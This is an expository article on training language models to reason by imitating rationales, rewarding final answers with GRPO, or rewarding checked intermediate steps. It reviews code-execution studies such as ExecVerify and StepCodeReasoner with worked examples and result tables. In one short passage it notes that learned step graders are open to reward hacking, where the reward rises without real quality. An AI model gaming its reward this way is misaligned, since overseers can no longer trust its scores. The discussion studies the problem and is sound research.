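# Rewarding checked reasoning steps instead of imitating written rationales

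## Three ways to train a model to reason

A large language model is a program that predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Given a question $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. It picks one, appends it and predicts again. The probability of a whole answer $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is therefore a product,

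$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

Many models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they give an answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a template that places the reasoning between one pair of tags and the answer between another. Developers can improve such reasoning by training the model to copy worked explanations, by rewarding it for correct final answers, or by rewarding it for correct intermediate steps. All three methods adjust the same token probabilities, but they differ in what determines which probabilities go up.

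A three-line program is enough to show the difference:

```
x = 3
x = x * 2
x = x - 2
```

Running the program sets x to 3, then 6, then 4. Suppose the question is what the final value of x is. A rationale is a written explanation of how to get from a question to its answer. Rationale A gives x as 6 after the second line and 4 after the third, while rationale B gives 5 and then 4. B reaches the right answer, but the 5 is wrong, and the 4 doesn't follow from it, since 5 − 2 is 3.

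### Imitation training

Imitation training, usually called supervised fine-tuning, takes a set of rationales as given and raises the probability of each token in them. People can write the rationales, but a stronger model can produce them more cheaply, in which case they are synthetic. The quantity that training minimises is the token-level cross-entropy loss:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

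Here $y$ is a rationale and answer from the training set. The less probable a token is under the model, the more it adds to the loss, whether or not the token is correct. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) writes several training methods in one common form, with a weight on each token's update. For imitation, that weight is "always set to 1".

Suppose that the model, on reaching the second line of the toy program, gives 6 a probability of 0.8 and 5 a probability of 0.1. At that token, rationale A adds −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22 to the loss and rationale B adds −ln 0.1 ≈ 2.30. Training on B pushes the score of 5 up in proportion to 0.9 and the score of 6 down in proportion to 0.8, while training on A pushes the score of 6 up in proportion to only 0.2. The false token therefore produces the larger update, because the model had given it little probability.

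Developers commonly use rejection sampling, which discards rationales that end in a wrong answer. Rationale B passes that filter. *Shape of Thought* (Chandra, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of such a rationale. The problem is to count the ways a student can choose four courses from six if English and at least one mathematics course are compulsory. The model's rationale splits the choices into three overlapping cases, miscounts, adds 3 + 3 + 3 and gets 9, which happens to be correct.

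### Outcome reward and GRPO

With an outcome reward, the model writes its own answers and a program scores only the end of each. Pang, Cao and Luo (2025), in *Reasoning Pattern Matters*, write the usual form as

$$R(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the final answer extracted from } y \text{ equals the reference answer} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. It needs questions and answers but no rationales. DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model this way, without supervised fine-tuning.

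A reward is not yet an update. Something has to turn it into a direction and a size, and the usual choice is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* introduced. The model answers the same question several times, and each answer receives an advantage:

$$\text{advantage} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{group mean}}{\text{group standard deviation}}$$

A positive advantage makes the tokens of that answer more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. An older method, PPO, trains a second model of comparable size to estimate how good an answer one should expect; GRPO uses the group's average instead and saves the memory. (The full objective also limits how far a single update can move the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.)

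Suppose a group of four answers to the toy question contains rationale A, with values (6, 4), rationale B, with values (5, 4), and two others with values (6, 3) and (5, 3). The outcome rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage, so the false 5 in B becomes more likely, as the true 6 in A does, while the true 6 in the answer that ended in 3 becomes less likely. In this group, the reward therefore provides no net information about the second line of the program.

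Dividing by the standard deviation matters when answers mostly agree. If only one answer in four is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the right answer gets +1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58 each. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook account, notes that the normalisation favours questions where nearly all attempts succeed or nearly all fail. When all four rewards are equal, none differs from the mean, and the group contributes nothing.

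### Checked step reward

A step reward is a reward for an intermediate step. Computing one by checking the step requires an underlying object, which is the thing the reasoning is about and whose state a program can read without querying the model. In the toy question, this object is the program run. In other tasks, it may be a formal proof, a puzzle board, an image or a rulebook.

Tang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ExecVerify*, combine step checks with an outcome reward in a single number:

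$$R = 2\left[(1-\alpha)\,R_{\text{outcome}} + \alpha\,R_{\text{steps}}\right]$$

$R_{\text{steps}}$ is the share of checked steps that are right, and $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5, divides the weight between the steps and the final answer. If the values after lines two and three count as the steps, the four toy answers get rewards of 2, 1.5, 0.5 and 0. A now scores above B, but B is still above the group's average, so its 5 still becomes more likely, though by less than before.

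The reward has to stay attached to its step to act on the 5 itself. *DeepSeekMath* describes a version of GRPO that does this by normalising the step rewards over the whole group and giving each token the sum of the normalised rewards from its step onward. A trained model scored the steps in the paper, but the arithmetic works equally well with a checker. The table compares the three calculations.

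| Values given | Outcome reward: every token | Mixed reward: every token | Reward kept on steps: first value | Reward kept on steps: second value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 4 (A) | +1 | +1.26 | +2 | +1 |
| 5, 4 (B) | +1 | +0.63 | 0 | +1 |
| 6, 3 | −1 | −0.63 | 0 | −1 |
| 5, 3 | −1 | −1.26 | −2 | −1 |

When each reward stays on its own step, the rewards for the two 6s total +2 and those for the two 5s total −2. The 5 in B comes out at zero because the reward for the correct 4 after it offsets the penalty.

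The results also depend on how "correct" is defined. Judged against the program run, B's final 4 is right and the 3 in the last row is wrong. A checker that tested whether each step follows from the previous one would reverse both verdicts, since 5 − 2 is 3.

### Who checks, and what gets checked

Here, a checker is a program, such as a Python interpreter, that decides whether a step is correct without using a trained model. A learned step grader, usually called a process reward model, estimates whether the step is correct. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that such graders can be biased or miscalibrated and are open to reward hacking, in which the reward rises but the quality it is meant to measure does not.

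Part of the explanation is how graders get their training labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes a common recipe in which a model continues a partial solution many times, and the label for the latest step is the fraction of continuations that reach the reference answer. If a model wrongly writes "5" but still reaches the correct answer, 4, in six of ten continuations, the false step gets a label of 0.6. The label measures how often the step precedes a correct answer, not whether the step is true. Human labels also contain errors, and *DeepSeekMath* puts the error rate in one carefully annotated set of step labels at about 20%.

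Studies that use real checkers differ in what they check. The mathematics module in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* (2026), for instance, checks the written reasoning itself by extracting numeric equalities from the model's text and testing them. Such a rule would catch "3 × 2 = 5", but it would have nothing to test if the model wrote only that x becomes 5.

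Tang and colleagues check answers to questions about the steps. They run a program, record which lines it executed and what its variables held, and generate questions with a single right answer, such as which statement runs next or what value a variable now has. This avoids parsing free text but leaves that text ungraded. A model could give a variable's value as 5 in its reasoning, correctly answer 6 when asked, and still be rewarded.

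In games and other tasks with moves, the checker can evaluate the model's actions. *Verifiable Process Rewards for Agentic Reasoning* (2026) uses a program that can already solve the task to score each action the model chooses. The method requires a reliable solver that provides a set of acceptable actions. Here too, the model can earn a good score with bad reasoning, since it can choose the right action for the wrong reason.

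### Four claims and the doubts about them

The argument for checking begins with the claim that imitation training does not distinguish true steps from false ones. This follows from the definition of the loss, but researchers dispute how much it matters. The evidence that most challenges the argument comes from Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*. They had a small model attempt 3,000 problems 16 times each, sorted the attempts by final answer into 22,222 right and 25,778 wrong, and trained separate models on each set. Models trained only on the wrong attempts reached 97.7% of the mathematics accuracy of models trained on the right ones. The researchers argue that imitation teaches habits, such as breaking a problem into parts and keeping a long derivation going, and that a slip in arithmetic leaves these habits intact.

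This is strong evidence that filtering by final answer helps little. It is weaker evidence that false steps are harmless, because a rationale with a wrong ending may consist mostly of true steps. Chandra and colleagues read ten wrong-answer rationales from one model and found that six had only minor problems, while four of ten right-answer rationales were fundamentally flawed. They then had a model write thoroughly false rationales, with invented formulas and incorrect lemmas, and mixed them into the training data of a two-billion-parameter model. Accuracy on 500 competition problems fell from 23% with no false rationales to 18% when a quarter of the data was false, 14% at half, 12% at three quarters and 8% when all of it was false. The model had solved 12% before any fine-tuning, so fine-tuning apparently still helped when half the rationales were false, but did harm when all of them were.

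Later training may also repair the damage from wrong rationales. Pang and colleagues trained a model to decide whether two numbers in company documents state the same fact. When they deliberately made 25% of the rationales wrong, the model scored about two points lower on F1 (a score that balances false alarms against misses) after imitation training. The difference almost disappeared after a further stage of outcome-reward training. Every case in this task follows the same fixed procedure, and I expect later training to repair less of the damage where each problem needs its own plan.

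The second claim is that outcome reward, the other common method, reinforces false steps whenever the final answer is right. In *FAPO*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that in three models, between 20% and 40% of responses with a correct final answer contained a flawed step. When they trained one model with outcome reward, its accuracy rose steadily while the flawed share stayed near 30%. These figures are estimates because a large language model judged the steps, and the same study found that many graders flag trivial issues such as unsimplified fractions.

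The main doubt is that flawed successes may be useful. Ding and colleagues found that they speed up early learning, when the model can seldom produce a fully sound solution. Penalising them from the start slowed early gains but led to better results later. Outcome reward can also favour correct steps over many samples, even if a single group of four doesn't show it. If a 6 leads to a final 4 more often than a 5 does, the 6 receives more positive advantages over thousands of samples.

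How well outcome rewards work seems to depend on the task. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model on 40 tasks. They measured whether a second model could reach an answer from the written reasoning without seeing the question, and how much the first model's own answer depended on that reasoning. The first measure fell on 17 tasks and the second on 19. Both rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. A small amount of imitation training on high-quality rationales beforehand raised both measures, which supports combining the methods.

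The proposal is to correct both of these faults by checking steps. The toy calculation supports this, although a reward spread over the whole answer may only weaken the push towards a false step. There is also early experimental support. In *DeepSeekMath*, GRPO with step scores beat GRPO with outcome scores on two mathematics benchmarks, although a learned grader supplied the scores. The obvious doubt is whether the checks cover enough of the reasoning. The rules in *Plug-and-Play Verifier for Decoupling Process Reward in Stabilizing Long-Horizon Agentic Reasoning* "verify their stated properties rather than all reasoning steps", and a chain of individually acceptable steps can still make no progress towards an answer.

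*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) shows a benefit and a drawback of rewarding the process in a very small model of half a billion parameters. The validity of the reasoning was 0.40 with outcome reward alone and rose to 0.60 with a reward weighted 90% on process and 10% on outcome. Process reward alone often produced text that was plausible line by line but contradicted itself overall.

The most ambitious claim is that skills learned from checked steps transfer better to tasks unlike those in training. Tang and colleagues argue that a model that copies explanations may fit the teacher's wording, whereas a model that has to report a variable's value must work it out, a skill that is useful in other programs. But imitation also transfers. In Yu and colleagues' distillation experiments, training a four-billion-parameter model on correct mathematics rationales raised its average on tests of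 general knowledge, science and coding from 27.4 to 37.3, and training on incorrect ones raised it to 38.9.

It is also unclear whether reward training teaches new skills. *DeepSeekMath* reports that reinforcement learning improved the majority vote over a batch of sampled answers without improving the chance that at least one of them was right. This suggests that the model became more reliable at choosing among solutions it could already produce. Similarly, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed the model's final output distribution but left its internal representations of arithmetic errors largely unchanged. Even so, the gains in *DeepSeekMath* extended beyond its training questions. Accuracy on a Chinese school-mathematics test rose from 84.6% to 88.8%, although the reinforcement learning used only questions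 related to two English benchmarks. None of these results directly compares rewarding checked steps with imitating written rationales. A fair test of transfer needs the same starting model, comparable training data for each method, and a task that neither method trained on.

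## Program execution: rewarding correct predictions of each step

Programs are well suited to such a test because an interpreter's record of a run, the execution trace, supplies correct answers to questions about intermediate steps with little extra work. Tang and colleagues' method, ExecVerify, used these traces to reward Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, an open coding model with seven billion parameters. The trained model outperformed a 32-billion-parameter model from the same family on questions about what programs do. It is harder to say how much of the improvement came from rewarding the steps.

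### Programs, traces and questions

A larger model, QwQ-32B, writes the training programs. It receives the name of a built-in Python method, such as the string method `rstrip`, and writes a function that uses it. Further instructions make the function harder, for example by requiring several method calls or an `if` nested inside a loop. About 65% of the final programs belong to the hardest of three levels, with control structures nested up to three deep. They are still short, averaging ten lines, and nearly half are about manipulating strings.

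The same model writes an input for each function and then varies that input. This gave about 479,000 pairs of program and input, of which 393,000 ran without errors, timeouts or very long outputs. Tang and colleagues then had the seven-billion-parameter model predict each output ten times and kept only the pairs it got right three times or fewer, which left 119,358. They were responding to the difficulty of two earlier datasets for imitation training. The same small model could solve about 70% of a sample from SemCoder at the first attempt, while QwQ-32B failed on 52% of a sample from CodeI/O. Their filter has no lower limit, so it also keeps pairs that the small model never solved.

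Running each program produces a trace, which fixed rules turn into questions. Each time a statement changes a variable, the rules produce a question about the variable's new value and type. Each time the program reaches an `if`, `for` or `while`, or jumps back to an earlier line, they produce a question about which line runs next. Each training example uses up to ten of these questions, with an average of 7.8 (4.6 about variables and 3.2 about the next line).

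### The reward for one short program

Consider a function that adds up the digits in a string, called with the input `"a4"`:

```
1  def f(s):
2      n = 0
3      for c in s:
4          if c.isdigit():
5              n = n + int(c)
6      return n
```

The loop first sets c to `'a'`, which is not a digit, so the program goes back to line 3. It then sets c to `'4'`, runs line 5 and returns to line 3. No characters are left, so the program ends at line 6 with the output 4. The rules produce ten questions about the steps inside the function. Four are about variables: n after line 2, c after each of the two characters, and n after line 5. Six are about which line runs next: three after line 3, two after line 4 and one after line 5.

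Suppose that the model predicts the output correctly but makes two mistakes along the way. It gives the second value of c as the integer 4 when it is the string `'4'`, and it has the program return straight after the first `if`. Eight of the ten answers are right, so with α = 0.5 the reward is

$$R = 2\left[(1-0.5)\times 1 + 0.5\times\tfrac{8}{10}\right] = 1.8.$$

The formula gives a perfect response a reward of 2. A response with the right output but ten wrong steps gets 1, as does a response with ten right steps but the wrong output.

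The prompt in the appendix confirms that the free-form reasoning is not scored. The model writes its step-by-step reasoning in one block and its answers, one per line, in another, and the reward compares only the answers with the trace. A next-line answer must match the source line exactly, including the indentation. Training still changes the reasoning, because the reasoning and the answers share a single advantage.

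Half of the reinforcement learning examples have no step questions. Instead, they ask the model to find an input that produces a given output. Since many inputs may do so, there is no single trace to ask about. The model gets a reward of 2 if its input produces that output when the program is run, and 0 if it doesn't.

Besides penalising false steps, the step reward can rank responses that all have the wrong output. An output reward gives GRPO no signal in that case. Tang and colleagues sample eight responses per prompt, so if a model solves a problem one time in ten, all eight will be wrong in 43% of groups (0.9⁸). With training problems chosen for their difficulty, this could matter a good deal, at least until the model improves.

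### Where the gain lies

Tang and colleagues measured the results with seven scores from three benchmarks. In CRUXEval, the model predicts either the output of a short Python function or an input that produces a given output. LiveCodeBench adds another test of output prediction. In REval, the model predicts whether a certain line executes (coverage), what a variable holds at a certain point (state), which line runs next (path), and what the program finally outputs.

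The base model averages 60.8. Reinforcement learning that rewards only the final prediction raises the average to 71.4, or to 76.3 with an imitation warm-up first. Using the step reward instead, after the same warm-up, raises it to 80.8, compared with 77.9 for the 32-billion-parameter model. The last two columns of the table show runs that rewarded only one kind of step question.

| Score | Base model | Output reward | Warm-up, output reward | Warm-up, step reward | Only next-line questions scored | Only variable questions scored |
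|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRUXEval, output | 61.0 | 74.9 | 83.5 | 85.6 | 84.1 | 84.9 |
| CRUXEval, input | 66.0 | 76.5 | 84.3 | 81.0 | 82.6 | 82.1 |
| LiveCodeBench, output | 58.0 | 72.2 | 81.0 | 82.3 | 80.9 | 82.3 |
| REval, coverage | 78.6 | 83.2 | 84.4 | 85.8 | 86.0 | 84.9 |
| REval, state | 51.7 | 65.1 | 67.2 | 74.5 | 68.8 | 75.7 |
| REval, path | 49.7 | 50.4 | 51.4 | 73.0 | 74.7 | 54.6 |
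| REval, output | 60.3 | 77.3 | 82.3 | 83.2 | 82.5 | 82.1 |
| Average | 60.8 | 71.4 | 76.3 | 80.8 | 79.9 | 78.1 |

The step reward adds the last 4.5 points, of which 3.1 come from path, 1.0 from state and 0.2 from coverage. The other four scores, which test whether the model can predict a whole output or input, add less than 0.2 in total because a 3.3-point fall in input prediction cancels most of the small gains in output prediction. The average of these four scores is 82.8 with the output reward and 83.0 with the step reward. Without path, the model trained with the output reward already has a higher overall average than the 32-billion-parameter model, at 80.5 compared with 79.5.

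REval's state and path questions are almost the same as the ones the model was rewarded for answering correctly in training, so the step reward directly improved the model at what it had practised. The improvement is still informative because nothing else in the pipeline had taught the model this skill. Between the base model and the end of output-reward training, the model's output score on REval rose by 22 points, while its path score rose by less than two.

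This result has two possible explanations. The model may have been predicting outputs without properly following the branches, in which case the step reward corrected a real weakness. Or it may have followed them adequately but been bad at this type of question, which requires copying a line exactly. Tang and colleagues give an example that fits the first explanation. A nested loop compares the elements of a list, with a condition that stops it from comparing an element with itself. The model trained on outputs overlooks the condition and reports a value from a line that has not yet run, while the model trained on steps correctly skips the line. But this is one hand-picked case, and the study doesn't include a more leniently marked version of the path test.

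When only one kind of question is scored, the model improves mainly on that kind. Compared with the output reward, scoring only next-line questions raises path by 23.3 points and state by 1.6, while scoring only variable questions raises state by 8.5 and path by 3.2. The small spillover is surprising, since it is hard to know which branch a program takes without knowing the values its condition depends on. In both runs the model still had to answer the unscored questions, but answering them without a reward led to little improvement. The reward may have taught the model to follow the program, or it may have taught it the required form of answer.

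The fall in input prediction has no clear explanation. It appears in all three runs with step questions and is largest when both kinds are scored. The denser reward on forward examples may have made them dominate the updates, so that the model learned less from the input examples trained alongside them.

### What the comparisons isolate

All the trained models in the table draw on the same 60,000 synthetic examples. Without the warm-up, all 60,000 are used for reinforcement learning. With it, 30,000 are used for imitation and 30,000 for reinforcement learning. Only the comparison between 76.3 and 80.8 therefore comes close to isolating the step reward. Even in that comparison, the step-reward model also has to answer up to ten extra questions per program, which makes it write more and work through the program's execution in more detail. A training run that asked all the questions but scored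 none of them, with α set to 0, would separate the two effects. Tang and colleagues tried α at 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which made almost no difference to the average, but they did not try 0.

Those three settings also give a rough idea of the noise. REval's output score ranged from 81.1 to 83.3 across them, a wider spread than the 0.9-point gain from the step reward. The gains in the path and state scores are far too large to be noise of this kind.

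Training begins with a warm-up in which the model imitates rationales written by QwQ-32B, after rejection sampling has removed those with wrong answers. Tang and colleagues include this stage because they think reinforcement learning alone would struggle to discover the basic patterns of reasoning about execution. Moving half the data from reinforcement learning to imitation adds 4.9 points, slightly more than the step reward adds later. CRUXEval's two scores and LiveCodeBench's score each rise by about eight or nine points, while the path score rises by one. In this experiment, imitation mostly improved whole predictions, while the step reward improved answers about individual steps.

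The main results don't include a model trained by imitation alone. The study has some imitation-only runs, but they compare datasets and ways of building them, use 15,000 examples, and cover only output prediction on two benchmarks. They therefore don't show how well imitation on the full 60,000 examples would perform, which is the baseline the step reward would have to beat.

### Does it carry over?

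Writing code differs most from the trained task, so it is the most interesting test of transfer. Tang and colleagues gave each model a second stage of reinforcement learning on programming problems, with the share of unit tests passed as the reward. A unit test runs a piece of code on a known input and checks the result. A model that had only this stage averaged 53.9 over nine scores. A model that first had the warm-up and output-reward training averaged 54.9, and one that had the step reward instead of the output reward averaged 57.1.

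The last comparison is again the matched one, and its gain of 2.2 points is broader than the gain on execution questions. Seven of the nine scores rise, by as much as five points on LiveCodeBench's easy problems, and the other two fall by less than a point. This is the study's best evidence that the model learned something general. It is also a little puzzling, because the step reward barely changed the model's ability to predict whole outputs. Perhaps keeping track of variables and branches helps a model write code in a way that output prediction doesn't measure. Repeated training runs would make the evidence more convincing, but the study reports none.

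The results on other programming languages are weaker evidence for the step reward. On a version of CRUXEval in Java, C++, C#, Go, JavaScript and PHP, the fully trained model beat the base model in every language, although all its synthetic training programs were in Python. But the comparison includes only the base model and the 32-billion-parameter one, so the gain could come from the warm-up or the output reward. The same is true of the gains from the whole pipeline on the smaller Qwen model and the Llama model.

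A test of 241 output-prediction tasks, on code that uses external libraries, does compare the step reward with the output reward. The base model scored 56.0, the output-reward model 62.5, the step-reward model 64.7 and the 32-billion-parameter model 70.4. The step-reward model's 2.2-point lead over the output-reward model amounts to about five tasks. With so few tasks, each score has a standard error of about three points, so the result is compatible with a small benefit from the step reward or none.

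These gains require more computing and engineering than imitation does, as Tang and colleagues acknowledge. In one stage of reinforcement learning, run on eight H100 graphics processors, the model writes about 512,000 responses, with 500 updates, 128 prompts per update and eight responses per prompt. Tang and colleagues also note that their data are limited to Python, mostly to built-in types, and to single functions or snippets. Checking takes so little work partly because of these restrictions. A short function without random numbers or outside files always produces the same trace, which is not true of much real software.

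### A study with an imitation-only model

*StepCodeReasoner* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes the comparison that ExecVerify lacks. It starts from the same seven-billion-parameter model and puts the checks inside the reasoning. A language model inserts print statements into each program after important assignments, after loops and before the function returns. The model in training must then alternate between reasoning and predicting what the next print statement will show. An interpreter supplies the true values. The reasoning between predictions is still unscored, but each checked value now appears at the point in the chain where it is used.

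The reward also stays attached to its step. Each predicted value receives an advantage relative to the other responses' predictions at the same point, plus a bonus:

$$A_i = A_i^{\text{group}} + 0.3\, r_i\,(1 + \text{share of later values that are right})$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 if the value is right and 0 if it is wrong. A right value followed only by right values gets a bonus of 0.6, a right value followed only by wrong values gets 0.3, and a wrong value gets nothing. The final answer has its own reward.

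The study reports eight scores from the same three benchmarks. Averaging them gives the following comparison.

| Training | Average of eight scores | REval, path |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 67.5 | 42.1 |
| Step reward, no imitation | 72.9 | 48.7 |
| Imitation, then output reward | 78.1 | 53.2 |
| Imitation, then step reward | 85.8 | 63.1 |

The step reward alone beats imitation alone by 5.4 points and does better on every score. The two methods use similar amounts of data, with 17,332 examples for imitation and 18,796 for reinforcement learning, but reinforcement learning takes more computing because the model writes five responses to each prompt in each of two passes. The third row may matter more to someone choosing a method, since it shows that imitation followed by an ordinary output reward did better than a step reward without imitation.

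Adding the step reward to imitation brings a further 7.7 points over the output reward. Unlike in ExecVerify, whole predictions also improve, with output and input prediction both rising by about four points on CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. The size of these differences warrants some caution because Wang and colleagues report two accuracies on CRUXEval's output task for the model trained by imitation and then output reward, 88.0% in one place and 84.5% in another. This 3.5-point discrepancy is nearly as large as the gain in output prediction.

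They also counted how many of the intermediate values were right. With imitation and an output reward, the model got 66.3% of them right and gave the correct final answer 84.5% of the time. With the step reward, the figures were 80.7% and 91.6%. This supports the complaint that a model can earn an output reward despite false steps, and it shows that a step reward reduces false steps without removing them. Some remain because a response can contain them and still earn most of the reward. In one of the study's worked examples, a response predicts three of six printed values wrongly but gives the right final answer, and earns 1.48 out of a possible 2.

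When the model had to answer directly, without print statements or intermediate values to fill in, its average fell from 91.1 to 84.8 on CRUXEval and from 86.5 to 77.0 on LiveCodeBench. These scores are slightly below the 86.0 and 77.7 of CodeReasoner, an earlier model of the same size trained with an output reward. Wang and colleagues conclude that their model has internalised execution as a general capability, but the results fit the more modest conclusion that it learned to use a written trace well and needs one to outperform CodeReasoner. Writing the trace takes about 1.5 times as many tokens as CodeReasoner uses.

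Transfer to writing code was also positive, though small. The model had no separate training stage for writing code, and it averaged 64.8 over three benchmarks, compared with 63.4 for the model it started from and 62.6 for CodeReasoner.

### Predicting results while writing code

Both of these methods first teach a model about execution, then check for benefits in programming. The earlier *CodeRL+* (Jiang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) trains a model on both together, without a separate imitation stage beforehand. When the model writes a program that fails its tests, it has to predict the final value of each of the program's variables, and its reward is the share it gets right. These exercises make up 40% of each batch.

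Compared with ordinary GRPO on the same programming problems, this raised the average code-writing score from 60.9 to 63.7 and accuracy in predicting outputs from 66.0 to 85.0. A version with questions only about inputs and outputs did worse on every task, so predicting the variables seems to help too. For each variable, the reward covers only the last value, so it is coarser than ExecVerify's. The gain in writing code is still about the same size, which suggests that this kind of transfer may not require a full record of the steps.

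*ANTE* (Ge, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to coding agents, which repair real software by reading files, editing them and running commands over many turns. Before each action, the agent writes a one-sentence summary of the situation and forecasts whether any test the action runs will pass and whether the command will finish cleanly. It then decides whether to trust the forecast or abstain. After the agent acts, the real result shows whether the forecast was right.

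Two training signals follow from this. The forecast itself learns by a form of imitation, with the actual result as the text to copy, so the label is always true. The decision earns a reward of α if the agent trusts a correct forecast and a penalty of γ if it trusts a wrong one, while abstaining has a small fixed cost. (This α is a different quantity from the one in ExecVerify.) The penalty is set by a target accuracy $q^*$:

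$$\gamma = \alpha\,\frac{q^*}{1-q^*}$$

With a target of 80%, for example, the penalty for a wrong forecast is four times the reward for a right one, so trusting a forecast breaks even at 80% accuracy. Ge and colleagues use these rewards to assign credit to single steps by comparing steps at which the agent made the same forecast in different attempts at the same task. The summary receives no direct training signal during reinforcement learning because nothing checks it.

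On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues, a 32-billion-parameter agent trained this way solved 57.2% of the issues. A matched agent without forecasts solved 51.0%, and one with forecasts but no credit for single steps solved 54.2%. At this size, forecasts and step credit therefore each added about three points. In a seven-billion-parameter agent, step credit added 1.8 points, about the standard error of the final score. The accuracy of the larger agent's forecasts rose from 44% to 69% during reinforcement learning. Here too, training began with imitation of 12,500 successful attempts at repairing software.

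The study's most striking claim is that the benefits transfer. Across eleven benchmarks of program prediction, logic, mathematics and science, the agent averaged 83.3, against 77.1 for the matched agent without forecasts, and it led on all eleven. The largest gain, from 63.3 to 80.0, was on a mathematics contest with only 30 questions, so it amounts to five more correct answers. Because this comparison omits the agent with forecasts but no step credit, it can't show whether the forecasts or the step credit helped. Still, the gains cover a wider range of tasks than in any of the execution studies above, and the experiment is worth repeating with more training runs.

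Maimon, Yoran and colleagues (2026) got a strong result without rewarding individual steps in *Self-Execution Simulation Improves Coding Models*. They first trained models to imitate about 80 million explanations that a language model had translated from real execution traces. On CRUXEval's output task, adding these explanations to the imitation data raised a seven-billion-parameter model's score from 48.5 to 75.5. They then used reinforcement learning, with a reward of +1 for the right final output and −1 for a wrong one.

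After the same kind of imitation, that simple reward raised the accuracy of Meta's Code World Model in predicting the outputs of competition programs from 30.3% to 89.6%. The explanations still helped after reinforcement learning, though by less than before. On these programs, the seven-billion-parameter model reached 79.7% with them and 75.7% without, and a three-billion-parameter model reached 66.4% with them and 57.1% without.

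Maimon and colleagues then had their model use this skill to check its own code. The model writes a solution, simulates it on the example tests and decides whether to submit or repair it. On one set of competition problems, this approach solved 63.2%, compared with 60.8% for a model trained only to write solutions and 65.3% when the repairs relied on real execution. Predicted results therefore gave about half the improvement of real ones. The model received only predicted outputs as feedback. The researchers would like to use the whole simulated run, which could show why a test fails, but their early attempts made training unstable. They suspect this is partly because there is no clear way to define a verifiable reward for the simulation itself. ExecVerify's questions are one possible way to define it, but none of these studies tried them on a model that had already learned from millions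 of real traces.

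## Program execution: imitating explanations written from real traces

The explanations that Maimon and colleagues translated from execution traces are unusually strong imitation data, because their values come from a program run rather than a model's guess. The studies below suggest that such data removes only some of the false steps, although it should remove most of the problem with imitation if the main fault is copying false steps. They also suggest that true steps may matter less than how the rationale is organised.

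### Turning a program run into prose

In *Code Execution as Grounded Supervision for LLM Reasoning*, Jung, Zhou and Chen (2025) start with Python programs for logic puzzles, mathematics and scientific computing, each paired with a written problem and an input. They drop programs that use randomness, crash or run for more than five seconds. They then use Snoop, a debugging tool, to log every function call, executed line and variable change, and discard logs of more than 300 lines.

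One of their programs converts 100 to base 7 by repeatedly dividing by 7. Without the entries for single lines, its log amounts to this:

```
call with num = 100
    call with num = 14
        call with num = 2
        return '2'
    return '20'
return '202'
```

A larger model, Qwen3-32B, turns the log into prose. Its instructions are to use the exact logged values, to write no code, and to reason as if it were tracing the program unaided. An illustrative translation in that style would be:

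> The input is 100, which is not below 7, so we divide it by 7 to get 14, remainder 2. Since 14 is not below 7 either, we divide again to get 2, remainder 0. Now 2 is below 7, so it is the first digit. Appending the remainders, last one first, gives 20 and then 202.

The values 14, 2, 20 and 202 are in the log. The remainders are not listed separately, so the translating model has to work them out.

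In the last stage, the model being trained receives the problem, the program and the input, and learns by ordinary imitation to write the explanation and the answer. Jung and colleagues produced about 15,000 examples and used them to train Qwen3 models with four and eight billion parameters.

### Errors in translation

For comparison, Jung and colleagues recreated an earlier method, CodeI/O, in which a teacher model explains the program without seeing a log. They used Qwen3-32B both to translate the logs and to write the CodeI/O explanations. OpenAI's o3 model checked a random sample of 200 and found no faulty steps in 91.5% of the translated rationales and 73.0% of the CodeI/O ones. Using the log therefore reduced the share of faulty rationales by about two thirds.

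One of the study's own translated rationales contains an arithmetic error. The problem asks which position survives when seventeen people stand in a circle and every third person is eliminated. The study presents the translated rationale, which ends at 13, as correct, and the CodeI/O rationale, which ends at 11, as wrong. Working through the eliminations by hand gives 11. When only 4, 11 and 13 are left, the translated rationale gives (3 + 2) mod 3 as 0 and removes 4. The remainder is actually 2, so 13 should be removed. Perhaps the program did something slightly different from its description, and the translating model adjusted the arithmetic to reach the logged answer. Imitation training would teach this false step along with the true ones.

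The table separates the coding test from the average of the six others, which cover mathematics, logic, science and exam questions.

| Training data | 4B, coding | 4B, other six | 8B, coding | 8B, other six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.2 | 58.9 | 45.8 | 60.3 |
| Solution code | 28.5 | 50.3 | 37.5 | 47.1 |
| Raw log | 8.3 | 41.1 | 33.5 | 43.1 |
| CodeI/O explanations | 39.3 | 59.9 | 37.1 | 61.4 |
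| Translated log | 44.5 | 60.9 | 58.2 | 62.1 |

Outside coding, the translated logs raise the untrained model's score by about two points, but they improve on CodeI/O's score by only a point or less. That gain over CodeI/O is small given how many errors were removed, and it could be noise. The advantage in coding is much larger, at 21 points for the bigger model. Since both methods use the same programs and writing model, comparing them comes fairly close to isolating the effect of the log.

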